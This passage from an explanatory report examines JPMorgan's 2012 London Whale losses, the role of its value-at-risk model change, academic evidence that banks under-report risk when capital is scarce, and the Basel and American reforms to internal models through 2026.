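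The cases against individuals collapsed. In August 2013 prosecutors in New York charged Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the trader Bruno Iksil, and Julien Grout, a junior trader, with fraud over how they valued the portfolio. The SEC also sued them. Speaking for the SEC's enforcement division, Canellos (2013) said in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan* that the two had exploited "massive shortcomings" in the bank's controls. Both men denied wrongdoing. Iksil agreed to testify, and the prosecutors did not charge him.

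A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in 2015, and Grout was in France, which does not extradite its citizens. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of his recent statements and writings. The SEC dropped its case the following month. JPMorgan had admitted that it lacked the controls to prevent the fraud, but no court convicted anyone of it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Achilles Macris, who ran the CIO's London operation, £792,900 for not being open with the regulator about the portfolio's problems.

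Iksil began giving his own account in 2016, in a letter to news organisations and later on a website. He said that the CIO's senior managers had devised, approved and monitored the strategy, that he had carried it out on their instructions, and that the "London Whale" nickname had made him the public face of other people's decisions.

The bank's records support part of this. At the end of January 2012 Iksil wrote that he saw no option but to "let the book simply die", meaning to stop trading and let the contracts expire. In March he drafted a comment for the daily results email saying that the results lagged by a material $600 million to $800 million. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that he was hiding a scheme from his superiors. They don't clear him of taking part in it, because he kept selling protection and knew that the reported values were too favourable.

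No regulator charged Ina Drew, the head of the CIO. She told the Subcommittee that some London staff had hidden important information from her. In a recorded call, probably from April, she told Martin-Artajo that it would be helpful, if appropriate, to "start getting a little bit of that mark back". She may have been pressing him to report a better figure, or making a fair request because she believed the prices were too low.

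All the charges against the traders concerned the values of their positions. Nobody faced charges over the VaR model, so no court heard evidence about why JPMorgan adopted it.

### Error and motive

The new model clearly had faults, but how much they contributed to the fall in VaR is still unknown. No inquiry published evidence that anyone entered the wrong spreadsheet formula on purpose, and dividing by a sum instead of an average is an easy mistake to make.

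The evidence on motive comes mostly from emails. The employee who compared the two models on 26 January expected final approval the following Monday and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The CIO was pressing the reviewers to finish at the time. The task force describes people correcting an overly conservative model but omits how much they needed the correction that week.

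The emails also count against the harsher reading, in which the CIO invented a model to escape its limit. In a discussion of the VaR figures for 9 January, a week before the breach, someone was already hoping for approval of the analyst's model, "as we speak", and thought it explained the changes in VaR much better. The breach explains the hurry but not why the CIO wanted a new model.

An older motive could explain that, because the CIO was also under orders to cut its risk-weighted assets (RWA). In mid-January it calculated the portfolio's RWA at $20.9 billion, while the bank's central modellers had calculated an average of $40.3 billion for December. The dates differ, so part of the gap may reflect changes in the market or in the portfolio. Still, this was a second measure on which the CIO's figure was about half of someone else's, and the lower figure again suited the CIO.

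The emails are therefore evidence that the CIO wanted a lower number and rushed the approval to get it, but they do not show that anyone there believed the number was false. Whether anyone did matters less to a supervisor than to a prosecutor, because people who sincerely believe a convenient result will also fail to check it.

### Whether the model change caused the losses

The common account that a spreadsheet error cost JPMorgan $6 billion is true only if the old model would have stopped the trades that the new one allowed.

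There is a good case that keeping the old model would have made the CIO's trades harder. Under that model, the CIO would have been over its VaR limit continuously from 16 January, and at twice the limit by 6 April. According to a JPMorgan presentation among the Senate Subcommittee's exhibits, a unit over its limit "must take immediate steps" to reduce its exposure, unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception. The temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, to $140 million, was due to end on 31 January. If the rest of the bank had a VaR of $75 million, uncorrelated with the CIO's $192 million, the bank's total would have been $206 million. Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, would then have had to sign a much larger exception than the one they approved in January.

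Dimon testified to Congress that the new model had let the CIO take more risk. His testimony is some evidence of this, because he had approved the higher limit and knew what the breach involved. But a chief executive may find it easier to blame a faulty model than managers who ignored their limits.

Events in March are better evidence that numbers could change behaviour. When a new calculation showed a jump in the portfolio's RWA, Drew wanted to discuss how to reduce it, and a colleague wrote that Drew did not want "any trades executed until we all discuss it". She already had other reasons for alarm, including the size of the positions, but a high figure on a measure she cared about helped to stop the trading within days. The VaR limit could have produced a similar figure two months earlier.

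The first reason to doubt that the model change explains the losses is how JPMorgan treated its limits. Senior managers had raised the VaR limit within days of the first breach, and the CIO kept trading while it exceeded its credit-spread limits many times over. If the bank had kept the old VaR model, managers might have raised the limit again.

Both precedents are weaker than they look. Dimon and Hogan agreed to the first limit increase after reading that a better model would soon end the breach. Without that forecast, they would have had to approve more risk with no technical reason to think the risk had not really increased. The CIO's own risk managers could disregard its credit-spread limits, but a breach of the bank-wide VaR limit went to the chief executive.

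A more serious objection is that VaR was the wrong measure for this loss. The old model's estimate of $192 million was about 3% of the $6.2 billion that JPMorgan eventually lost. VaR estimates the loss on a bad day, but the CIO could not close its positions in a day. In April, its staff calculated that its $82.2 billion position in the main American index equaled 10 to 15 days of trading by the entire market. If the CIO could have accounted for a fifth of that trading without moving the price against itself, it would have needed 50 to 75 days to close the position.

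Extending the old VaR over that period with the square-root rule gives between $1.4 billion and $1.7 billion. The actual loss was about four times as large, partly because the rule doesn't account for other traders moving against the bank. So even a perfect one-day VaR would have been little help to Dimon in estimating how much the bank could lose, though it could still have limited the size of the position.

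In late January, the CIO would have had to cut its VaR by 28%, from $132 million to $95 million, to get back within its limit. It had estimated that closing a third of the book would cost about $500 million, so at that rate a 28% cut would have cost roughly $420 million. The actual cost might have been lower, because the traders could have started by reversing the trades that had raised VaR. According to an internal explanation of the breach, these were positions added in an index of riskier companies to balance the book.

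If the CIO had then stayed at $95 million, its positions in April would have carried about half the risk that the old model showed for its actual positions. If losses grow in proportion to risk, JPMorgan would have lost about $3.1 billion instead of $6.2 billion. If losses grow with the square of risk, because selling a larger position also moves the price further, it would have lost about $1.5 billion. These estimates leave out the cost of the January cuts and assume that the smaller portfolio would have been a scaled-down copy of the real one. But the CIO moved from short risk to long risk over the quarter, so a portfolio limited in January might have lost money in different months, or gained when credit markets weakened in May.

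On these assumptions, the model change accounts for between half and three quarters of the loss if JPMorgan would have enforced the old limit, and for almost none of it if managers would have kept granting exceptions. The record does not show which they would have done. It does support the narrower conclusion that the new model removed the one limit whose breach had been reported to the chief executive, just before the CIO made its largest trades. The CIO made those trades to avoid the cost of closing positions and to meet its RWA target, and it would have had both reasons under either model.

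## What data from other banks show about self-reported risk

JPMorgan justified its new value-at-risk (VaR) model by saying that the old one overstated risk. VaR models at large American banks usually had this fault in the late 1990s. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examines the daily trading results and 99% VaR figures of six of these banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded the reported VaR on 16 of the banks' combined total of about 3,600 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 36 such days. At four of the banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than three times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on one day in a hundred.

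Much of this excess had innocent causes. The trading results included fees, which VaR left out. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, exceptions rose to about 1% of days. Some banks also added up the VaR of separate units, as if all of them would have their worst day together. Supervisors penalised banks when their models had too many exceptions but never when they had too few, which Manganelli (2001) listed among the causes in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*. The three banks with the most inflated figures had the least modelling experience, so they may have been leaving a margin for their own mistakes.

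The six banks averaged about one exception a year, while the green zone allows up to four. If daily trading results are normally distributed, a bank could understate its VaR by 8% and still expect only four. These results don't fit the suspicion that banks always push VaR as low as supervisors will tolerate. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) repeats that suspicion, citing research from 2008.

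The banks' caution did not help them when markets changed. Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simple formula that forecasts risk from a bank's recent profits and losses, without information about its positions. During those three months, the formula's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaR changed by between −20% and +30%.

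This pattern recurred on a larger scale in the 2008 crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. The banks' VaR was roughly twice as high as it should have been before June 2007 and much too low afterwards. Nearly all the days when losses exceeded VaR came during the crisis.

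O'Brien and Szerszen traced this to models that adjusted slowly. Most of the banks applied past price changes to their current positions, using about three years of data on average and adding new data with a lag of about a month. Suppose such a model has 750 days of normally distributed results, and the market's volatility suddenly doubles. Even with no lag, the 99% VaR rises by only about 5% after one month and 18% after one quarter, when it should have doubled. The bank would have six or seven exceptions in that quarter even if nobody had tried to understate the risk.

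### The same portfolio at different banks

Exceptions show whether a bank's VaR was too low for its own positions, but not how much that figure depends on the bank's choice of model. In 2012 and 2013 the Basel Committee tested this by giving large banks identical imaginary portfolios and asking each to calculate the risk with its own models. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) covered the first round, with 15 banks and mostly simple positions. For a diversified portfolio, about a quarter of the variation in the results came from supervisors setting different multipliers for different banks, and banks' modelling choices were another important source.

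Seventeen banks from nine countries took part in the second round in June 2013. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes 42 portfolios, including complex products that the first round had left out. Teams of supervisors also visited six of the banks to find out why their results differed. For one portfolio that combined all the individual positions outside credit tranches, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million across banks. The range was the same when the Committee applied a multiplier of three to every bank, so the differences came entirely from the models.

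About a third of this spread disappeared when the Committee recalculated VaR using the same length of price history, the same method of extending a one-day figure to ten days and the same way of picking out the 99th percentile for all the banks. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that each bank's systems calculated for the same positions on the same past days.

Banks also disagreed about how far the positions offset each other. Combining the positions cut VaR by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank, compared with adding up the separate figures. If the separate figures totalled €100 million, the bank with the smallest reduction would report €40 million and the bank with the largest would report €13 million. In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) also had to judge how far its long and short credit positions offset each other, and these results show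 that banks with approved models could reach very different answers.

Ten banks also modelled hedged tranches and similar credit products, the kind that the CIO traded. Their results for the comprehensive risk measure (CRM) varied more than those for VaR. Two banks had left changes in correlation out of their VaR models, which the rules allowed if a bank's tranche positions were small, and they reported much lower figures. The standardised charge, which set a floor under the CRM, varied more than any of the modelled measures because its formula used each bank's own estimates of default and loss.

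The threefold range shows that a bank wanting a lower figure could replace one defensible model with another and cut its requirement by more than half. It does not prove that the banks with low figures were gaming the rules. The Committee did not try to judge which models were right, and it thought some variety was desirable because banks with identical models might all sell at the same time. The portfolios were imaginary, so a bank might have modelled a product poorly because it never traded it.

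Banks' models have since moved closer together. The European Banking Authority (EBA) repeats the exercise every year for EU banks that use internal models for market risk. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covered 43 banks and measured how far apart the middle half of them were:

| Measure in the 2025 exercise | EBA's dispersion score | A bank at the 75th percentile reports this much more than one at the 25th |
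|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | 33% |
| Stressed VaR | 27% | 74% |
| Incremental risk charge (defaults and rating changes) | 43% | 151% |
| Estimated capital requirement | about 21% | about 53% |

The score for VaR has halved in four years, from 27% in 2021. But the score for stressed VaR rose from 21% to 27% in the latest exercise, and the score for the incremental risk charge has barely changed since 2021.

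Some disagreements in these exercises have causes unrelated to risk. The dispersion in banks' opening valuations of the currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record currency forwards. Comparing only banks that replay past prices also reduces the spread in VaR but does not eliminate it. Agreement between banks is limited evidence that their figures are accurate. The VaR figures of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied rose together during the crisis, but all were too low.

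### Banks short of capital

Researchers try to separate deliberate under-reporting from honest error by looking for banks that would gain more than others from a low risk figure. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) asked whether a bank has more exceptions after its capital has fallen, when raising more capital is expensive. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

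Exceptions are a good measure for this purpose because an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 of them in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk the bank takes. If a bank doubles its positions, an accurate VaR doubles too. The overall average of 0.54 looks close to ideal, but it hides large swings:

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
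| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |

Begley and colleagues measured capital as a share of total assets instead of using the regulatory ratio, which depends partly on VaR and so would improve automatically if a bank under-reported its risk. They compared each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter, so neither a bank's usual modelling skill nor a market-wide shock could explain the result. A fall of one standard deviation in capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. That is a large fall, such as from the sample median of 5.2% of assets to about 3.2%.

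They estimated that such a bank reported a VaR about 20% too low. This is plausible, because with normally distributed results, a bank that reports 80% of its true VaR should have about two exceptions a quarter instead of 0.63. The link between capital and exceptions was also stronger when a bank had more to gain from reporting a low VaR: when it had a large trading business, after its share price fell, and in the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed.

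The backtesting penalty is a weak deterrent here because it comes late. If the bank with the portfolio that needs $221 million of capital reports only 80% of its VaR, it needs $177 million and frees $44 million. It can then expect about eight exceptions a year, which raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75. If it then goes back to reporting an accurate VaR, the higher multiplier raises its capital requirement by $55 million. If it under-reports for a year during a crisis, when capital costs 12 percentage points more than debt, it gains $5.3 million. If the penalty lasts a year after the crisis, when capital costs only six points more, it loses $3.3 million. Under-reporting is therefore profitable even if the supervisor is certain to impose the penalty.

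Begley and colleagues therefore suggested making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank under-reported. They also suggested comparing a bank's exceptions with the average at other banks in the same quarter, since a market shock should affect them all. They cite theoretical work by Jean-Edouard Colliard that considers penalising banks for large losses, much as the precommitment proposal of the 1990s would have done.

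### The jump at the edge of the green zone

An honest mistake could explain the link between low capital and later exceptions. Suppose a bank's model misses the risk of its mortgage securities. When the securities fall in value, the bank loses capital, and it continues to have exceptions for as long as it holds them and uses the same model.

Begley and colleagues looked for a point where the incentive changes suddenly but the quality of the model should not. They used the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which lies between four and five exceptions in a year. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with about four and stay in the green zone, so it has a strong reason to avoid another. A bank with four can expect to finish with about five, so it will probably face the supervisor's questions and a higher multiplier anyway and has less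 to lose from another.

The two banks' models are probably about equally good, because a single exception can easily be bad luck. If exceptions depended only on model quality, the average number in the next quarter should rise gradually with the past count, but if incentives also matter, it should jump at the boundary.

Banks with two or three exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while banks with four to seven averaged 2.48, almost five times as many. After adjusting for capital, the bank and the quarter, the gap was still more than one exception. Low capital also had a stronger effect above the boundary between three and four exceptions. When Begley and colleagues repeated the test at other counts, where the penalty does not change, they found nothing meaningful.

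However, only 24 of the 445 observations in this part of the study were in the yellow group, and to get enough of them, the researchers had to compare banks with quite different records. A bank with four to seven exceptions over three quarters has averaged about 1.8 a quarter, and one with two or three has averaged about 0.8. If both kept their models, the first would have about twice as many exceptions in the next quarter. A persistently bad model could therefore explain a good part of the fivefold gap, though not all of it.

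The main result also depends on data from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of capital was no longer distinguishable from zero in the comparison that adjusts for bank and quarter. This is consistent with banks under-reporting only when capital is very expensive, but also with some banks' models failing in the crisis while others did not.

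Begley and colleagues thought it unlikely that large, sophisticated banks would differ in this way, since they update their models often. But three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied improved their VaR figures during the crisis, while VaR at the other two rose very slowly despite continuing large losses. If banks like these two were also the ones losing capital, honest error would produce much of the pattern. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping 2007 and by adjusting for each bank's earlier exceptions, and the effect of capital remained in both tests.

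They also found that the reported VaR responded less to market volatility when a bank had little capital. This could mean that the bank chose assumptions to keep VaR low, or that its model was slow to reflect changes in the market. The two can be hard to tell apart because a bank can also choose to leave a slow model alone, and one that is short of capital has little reason to hurry an update that would raise its VaR.

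The study is good evidence that weak banks' VaR figures were less reliable in the crisis, and moderate evidence that incentives were part of the reason. It provides little evidence about JPMorgan in 2012, which was profitable and not short of capital. The pressure at JPMorgan was on one unit, the CIO, and a study that compares whole banks by their capital would miss this kind of incentive.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

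Loans allow a more direct test, because several banks often lend to the same company. Each bank has to estimate the probability that the company will default within a year, and their estimates should be similar. The terms of each loan should make little difference, since a company that defaults on one loan usually counts as in default on all of them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how German banks responded to Basel II. From 2007, a group of 45 large banks began to move their loans to the internal ratings-based approach, under which a bank's own estimate of default risk helps set its capital requirement. The banks moved one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve each model. They also reported default estimates for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates had no effect on capital requirements.

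A company could therefore have a loan from one bank whose estimate determined capital and another from a bank whose estimate did not. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. The median estimate was 0.38%. If it should have been 0.49% to 0.54%, a bank should have needed €5.9 million to €6.1 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million, instead of €5.2 million.

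The low estimates were also below actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, banks put the average default probability of loans under the new approach at 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. For loans not yet moved to the new approach, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that. The gap between the two groups' errors was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012, by which time the German economy had recovered. An unexpected recession probably doesn't explain this gap, because it should have affected both groups.

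Part of the 22% to 29% difference may come from cautious estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval. Banks had a reason to make those models look prudent, and the estimates did turn out a little high. This caution would not explain why the estimates that determined capital were too low in every year.

The shortfall was largest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, capital rises steeply with the default probability for the safest borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by the probability that the bank reported:

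| Reported default probability | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the reported figure | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported figures | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By this calculation the 45 banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

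The table exaggerates the contrast between the groups. If a bank's estimates of default risk are honest but imprecise, the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk it underestimated by chance, and they will default more often than predicted. The loans with the highest estimates should then default less often than predicted. They defaulted more often, so chance errors can't explain the whole table. Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks for the same company in the same year. This comparison avoids the problem because it doesn't group loans by their estimates.

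Other researchers have found similar effects. Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared risk estimates from American banks that had lent jointly to the same company, and found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche studied banks in many countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets after supervisors approved a bank's models, especially at weakly capitalised banks.

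A fall in risk weights after approval is, on its own, weak evidence that a bank is understating its risk. Regulators meant the new approach to require slightly less capital on average, to reward banks for the cost of adopting it. It also gave banks a reason to lend more to safe companies, as German banks did, and safer loans should have lower risk weights. To show that a low figure is wrong, researchers need something to compare it with, such as another bank's estimate for the same borrower or the defaults that followed.

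### How an estimate can be too low without a lie

Behn and colleagues found that when a bank moved an existing loan to the new approach, its estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. This suggests that banks did not simply rewrite their figures, and the researchers do not accuse them of fraud. The problem was mainly in new loans. Among loans that ended up under the new approach, estimates were too low by a larger margin for those made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still waiting for approval to move to the new approach showed no such difference.

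This could happen through the judgments that go into a model. A default estimate depends mostly on a company's accounts, but it can also include a loan officer's view of the company's management or competitors. Once a negative view increases the capital the bank must hold, the loan officer has less reason to record it. The model's results could then become less accurate even if its formula stayed as the supervisor approved it.

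A "winner's curse" could produce low estimates without even this much bias. Suppose three banks honestly estimate the same company's default probability at 0.7%, 1.0% and 1.3%, and the true figure is 1.0%. The first bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and is most likely to make the loan. The official records then show 0.7%, although the three estimates were right on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened to some extent.

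The researchers argue that banks knew their default estimates were too low, mainly because of the interest rates they charged. Loans under the new approach had lower default estimates but higher interest rates, averaging 8.8% compared with 7.9% for other loans, and the difference remained for loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would normally charge less. The evidence is limited because the German records do not include interest rates. The researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000 of the several hundred thousand yearly observations.

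Another possibility is that the rules were too rigid. A bank needed permission to change an approved model, and supervisors became suspicious if its staff overrode the results too often, so it might have been stuck with estimates it knew were out of date. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But loans under the advanced version of the approach, where banks also estimated their losses in a default, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the simpler version. The difference was not statistically reliable once Behn and colleagues adjusted for the bank and the borrower, but it doesn't support the idea that more freedom would have helped.

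The German supervisors had approved all of these models. They generally examined the models one at a time, each covering far fewer loans than Behn and colleagues had in total, and they could not see the interest rates. The approved models were also slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. A model can rank borrowers correctly while underestimating all their default probabilities, and a supervisor who mainly checks the ranking will approve it.

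## How regulators limited internal models, 2012 to 2026

After investigating JPMorgan's losses, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that banks be required to disclose any new model that substantially lowered their measured risk or required capital, and that regulators then investigate the model. It also recommended that banks record the purpose of each hedge when they set it up, and that regulators investigate large or lasting breaches of risk limits.

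A rule like this is useful because a regulator can apply it before knowing whether the model is wrong. In January 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had emails about the new value-at-risk (VaR) model in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) but did not ask about it. Under the Subcommittee's proposal, a forecast that VaR would fall by 44% would have been enough to start an investigation. However, regulators would have to examine many legitimate improvements, and a bank could stay below the threshold by making a change in steps, since five successive cuts of 13% halve a figure.

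American rules in force since January 2013 require a bank to notify its supervisor promptly of any change to its capital models that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets (RWA). EU rules require permission for changes to such models above set thresholds. Neither set of rules covers a model that a bank uses only for its own limits, as JPMorgan used its 95% value-at-risk (VaR) model.

Those models fall under general guidance on model risk. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks, which have up to $30 billion of assets, that it did not require them to validate their models every year. American regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for all banks, in April 2026. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has become stricter, and since May 2024 it has expected banks with approved capital models to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk across the bank.

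The recommendation on hedges had a clearer result. In December 2013 American regulators completed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. The rule required a bank to document a hedge at the time of the trade if one desk was hedging another desk's risks, as the CIO said it was doing.

The Basel Committee wanted capital requirements to depend less on banks' internal models. It published its first plans for new trading rules in May 2012, a week before JPMorgan disclosed its losses, and agreed the final version in January 2019.

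### Expected shortfall and longer holding periods

The reform replaced both VaR and the stressed VaR of Basel 2.5 with one measure, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. A bank has to estimate it for a year of severe market stress, so a calm period no longer lowers the result. The assumed holding period also varies with how hard a risk is to sell or hedge. Before the adjustment for stress, a portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million gives these results if all its risk is of one type:

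| Type of risk | Holding period in trading days | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates in the main currencies, shares of large companies | 10 | $74 million |
| Credit spreads of safer companies | 40 | $148 million |
| Credit spreads of riskier companies | 60 | $181 million |
| Volatility of credit spreads | 120 | $256 million |

These periods are better than using ten days for everything, but they depend on the type of risk, not on the bank's share of the market. In April 2012 the CIO would have needed perhaps 50 to 75 days to close its position in the main American index of safer companies, which now has a period of 40 days.

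The Committee lowered the usual multiplier from 3 to 1.5 because the new measure already accounts for market stress and the time needed to exit positions. If the example portfolio's standard deviation rises to $25 million in the stress year, the bank needs about $277 million of capital if the risk comes from main-currency interest rates, or $555 million if it comes from the credit spreads of safer companies. Basel 2.5 required $772 million in either case. Separate charges, including one for defaults, are added to these amounts.

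The reform also limits how much a bank can reduce its measured risk by assuming that different markets offset each other. The bank calculates its expected shortfall once with its own correlations and once by adding up the separate figures for interest rates, currencies, shares, commodities and credit spreads, then averages the two results. If the expected shortfall is $50 million for interest rates and $50 million for currencies, a model that treats them as uncorrelated gives a total of about $71 million. Adding them gives $100 million, so the bank must use the average of about $85 million.

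None of this removes the conflict of interest, because a model that halves every measured price movement still halves the capital charge. The Committee dealt with this conflict through the conditions banks must meet to use a model at all.

### Approval desk by desk

Under the 1996 rules a supervisor approved a model for the whole bank, so the threat to withdraw it was hardly believable. The new rules make each trading desk qualify separately, so a supervisor can withdraw a model from one desk without affecting the others. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes how American regulators propose to apply this. A desk must have one strategy, book its trades together and work under common limits. It also needs a written policy of a kind the CIO's credit portfolio lacked, approved by senior management and covering the desk's hedging strategy and what happens when it breaches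 a limit.

Each desk then has to pass two tests every quarter, one of which is backtesting. Under the Basel standard, a desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to a 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to a 97.5% VaR. A desk that reports half its true VaR should reach 13 exceptions to the 99% VaR in about five months if its results are normally distributed. But a desk whose 99% VaR covers only 97% of days would still pass about 96% of the time. The Committee kept the stricter green, yellow and red zones for the bank as a whole.

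The other test, profit-and-loss attribution, compares the risk model's daily results with those from the pricing systems that the bank uses for its accounts, for the same positions. A risk model usually simplifies, for example by using one credit spread for a whole group of companies, and the test shows how much this changes the results.

The Basel version of the test uses two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures whether the two sets rank the days in the same order, and a desk fails below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores the order and measures how different the two distributions are. For each possible result, it compares the share of days below that result in the two sets, and it reports the largest gap. A desk fails above 0.12. With normally distributed results, four kinds of model would score as follows:

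| Model | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every profit and loss | 1.00 | 0.16 | Fails |
| Has a random daily error of $2 million, on a desk with a true standard deviation of $10 million | 0.98 | below 0.01 | Passes |
| Has the same error, on a hedged desk with a true standard deviation of $2 million | 0.69 | 0.08 | Fails |
| Gives profits and losses of the right size but on unrelated days | 0 | 0 | Fails |

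The model in the top row has the same kind of fault as JPMorgan's 2012 spreadsheet. The test would catch this fault if the faulty formula also produced the daily results used in the comparison. It would not catch traders who overvalue their positions, because it checks the model against the bank's own prices.

Hedged desks have more trouble qualifying, as the third row shows. The model's error is no larger than on the unhedged desk, but there is less real movement for it to match. A desk that bets on market direction can therefore qualify with a cruder model than a desk that has hedged its risk away. *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, a Risk.net editorial on the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), called this paradoxical.

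The American proposal of March 2026 would drop the rank correlation and keep only the gap between the distributions. The hedged desk in the table would then pass, which answers the objection. But the model in the bottom row would also pass, even though it is useless for predicting any particular day. This may matter less than it seems, because backtesting would still compare the model's VaR with the losses that followed.

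A desk that fails backtesting would have to switch to the standardised approach immediately. A desk that falls slightly short on the attribution test would keep its model, but the bank would lose part of the capital saving. Under the Basel formula, if such desks account for 40% of the standardised charge, the bank loses 20% of the saving on all its modelled desks. If the standardised charge were $500 million and the modelled charge $300 million, its capital requirement would rise by $40 million. Simpson Thacher notes that the American version would suspend all automatic consequences of the attribution test for three years.

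### Risks with too little data

A bank can include a risk in its main model only if it has enough real prices for that risk. The Basel standard requires at least 24 a year with no long gaps, or 100 a year regardless of gaps. A tranche that trades once every 22 days would fail because it would have only about twelve prices a year. The rule addresses one fault of the CIO's model, which treated repeated prices as evidence that a tranche was stable.

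For each risk that fails, the bank adds a separate charge based on a stress scenario. The total depends heavily on whether these scenarios are assumed to happen together. For ten such risks with a charge of $10 million each, the general Basel formula, which assumes that the risks are fairly closely related, gives a total of $65 million. If they are treated as independent, the total is $32 million. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the treatment of some of these risks as independent among the main changes since the 2023 American proposal.

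The Committee excluded index tranches and other securitisations from internal models entirely. This abolished the comprehensive risk measure, which JPMorgan's traders had tried to lower by disputing how it was calculated. A bank could still model untranched indices, such as those in the CIO's portfolio, if the desk that held them qualified.

### The standardised result

Every bank in the new system must apply the regulators' formula to all its desks, including those with approved models. The formula uses the bank's own figures for how much it would gain or lose when each market price moves, but regulators set the size of the price movements and the correlations between them.

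The bank runs the formula three times, with normal, higher and lower correlations, and must use the highest total, so that the charge doesn't rely on one guess about correlation. For example, a long and a short position might each have a charge of $100 million, in markets with a standard correlation of 0.9. At that correlation they largely offset each other, which leaves a charge of $45 million. At the higher correlation of 1, the charge is zero. At the lower correlation of 0.8, it is $63 million, so the bank must use that figure. The CIO's traders could not have changed it by arguing that their hedges were better than the formula assumed.

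The American agencies call the formula a "credible fallback" in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). A supervisor who knows exactly how much capital a desk would need without its model can credibly threaten to withdraw permission to use the model.

### The 72.5% output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a limit for all internal models together. Under the output floor, a bank's total RWA may not be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. For a bank with standardised RWA of $100 billion, it works like this:

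| RWA from the bank's models | RWA that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $90 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $60 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $30 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

A bank whose models give $60 billion, already below the floor, gains nothing by halving that figure. Models can lower the standardised figure by at most 27.5%, whereas the floor under the comprehensive risk measure had allowed a reduction of up to 92% on the products it covered.

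Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it can leave an extreme result in one business unchanged. Suppose the standardised $100 billion consists of $80 billion for loans and $20 billion for trading. If the bank's models give $72 billion for loans and $5 billion for trading, the total is $77 billion and the floor has no effect, although the trading figure is only a quarter of the standardised one.

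The floor also brings back some of banks' old reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay higher interest. A $100 million loan to a company without a credit rating has a standardised weight of 100%, so a bank at the floor needs $5.8 million of capital for it, whatever the borrower's risk. Under its own model, the bank would need $2.4 million if the borrower had a 0.1% chance of default and $12 million if the chance were 5%.

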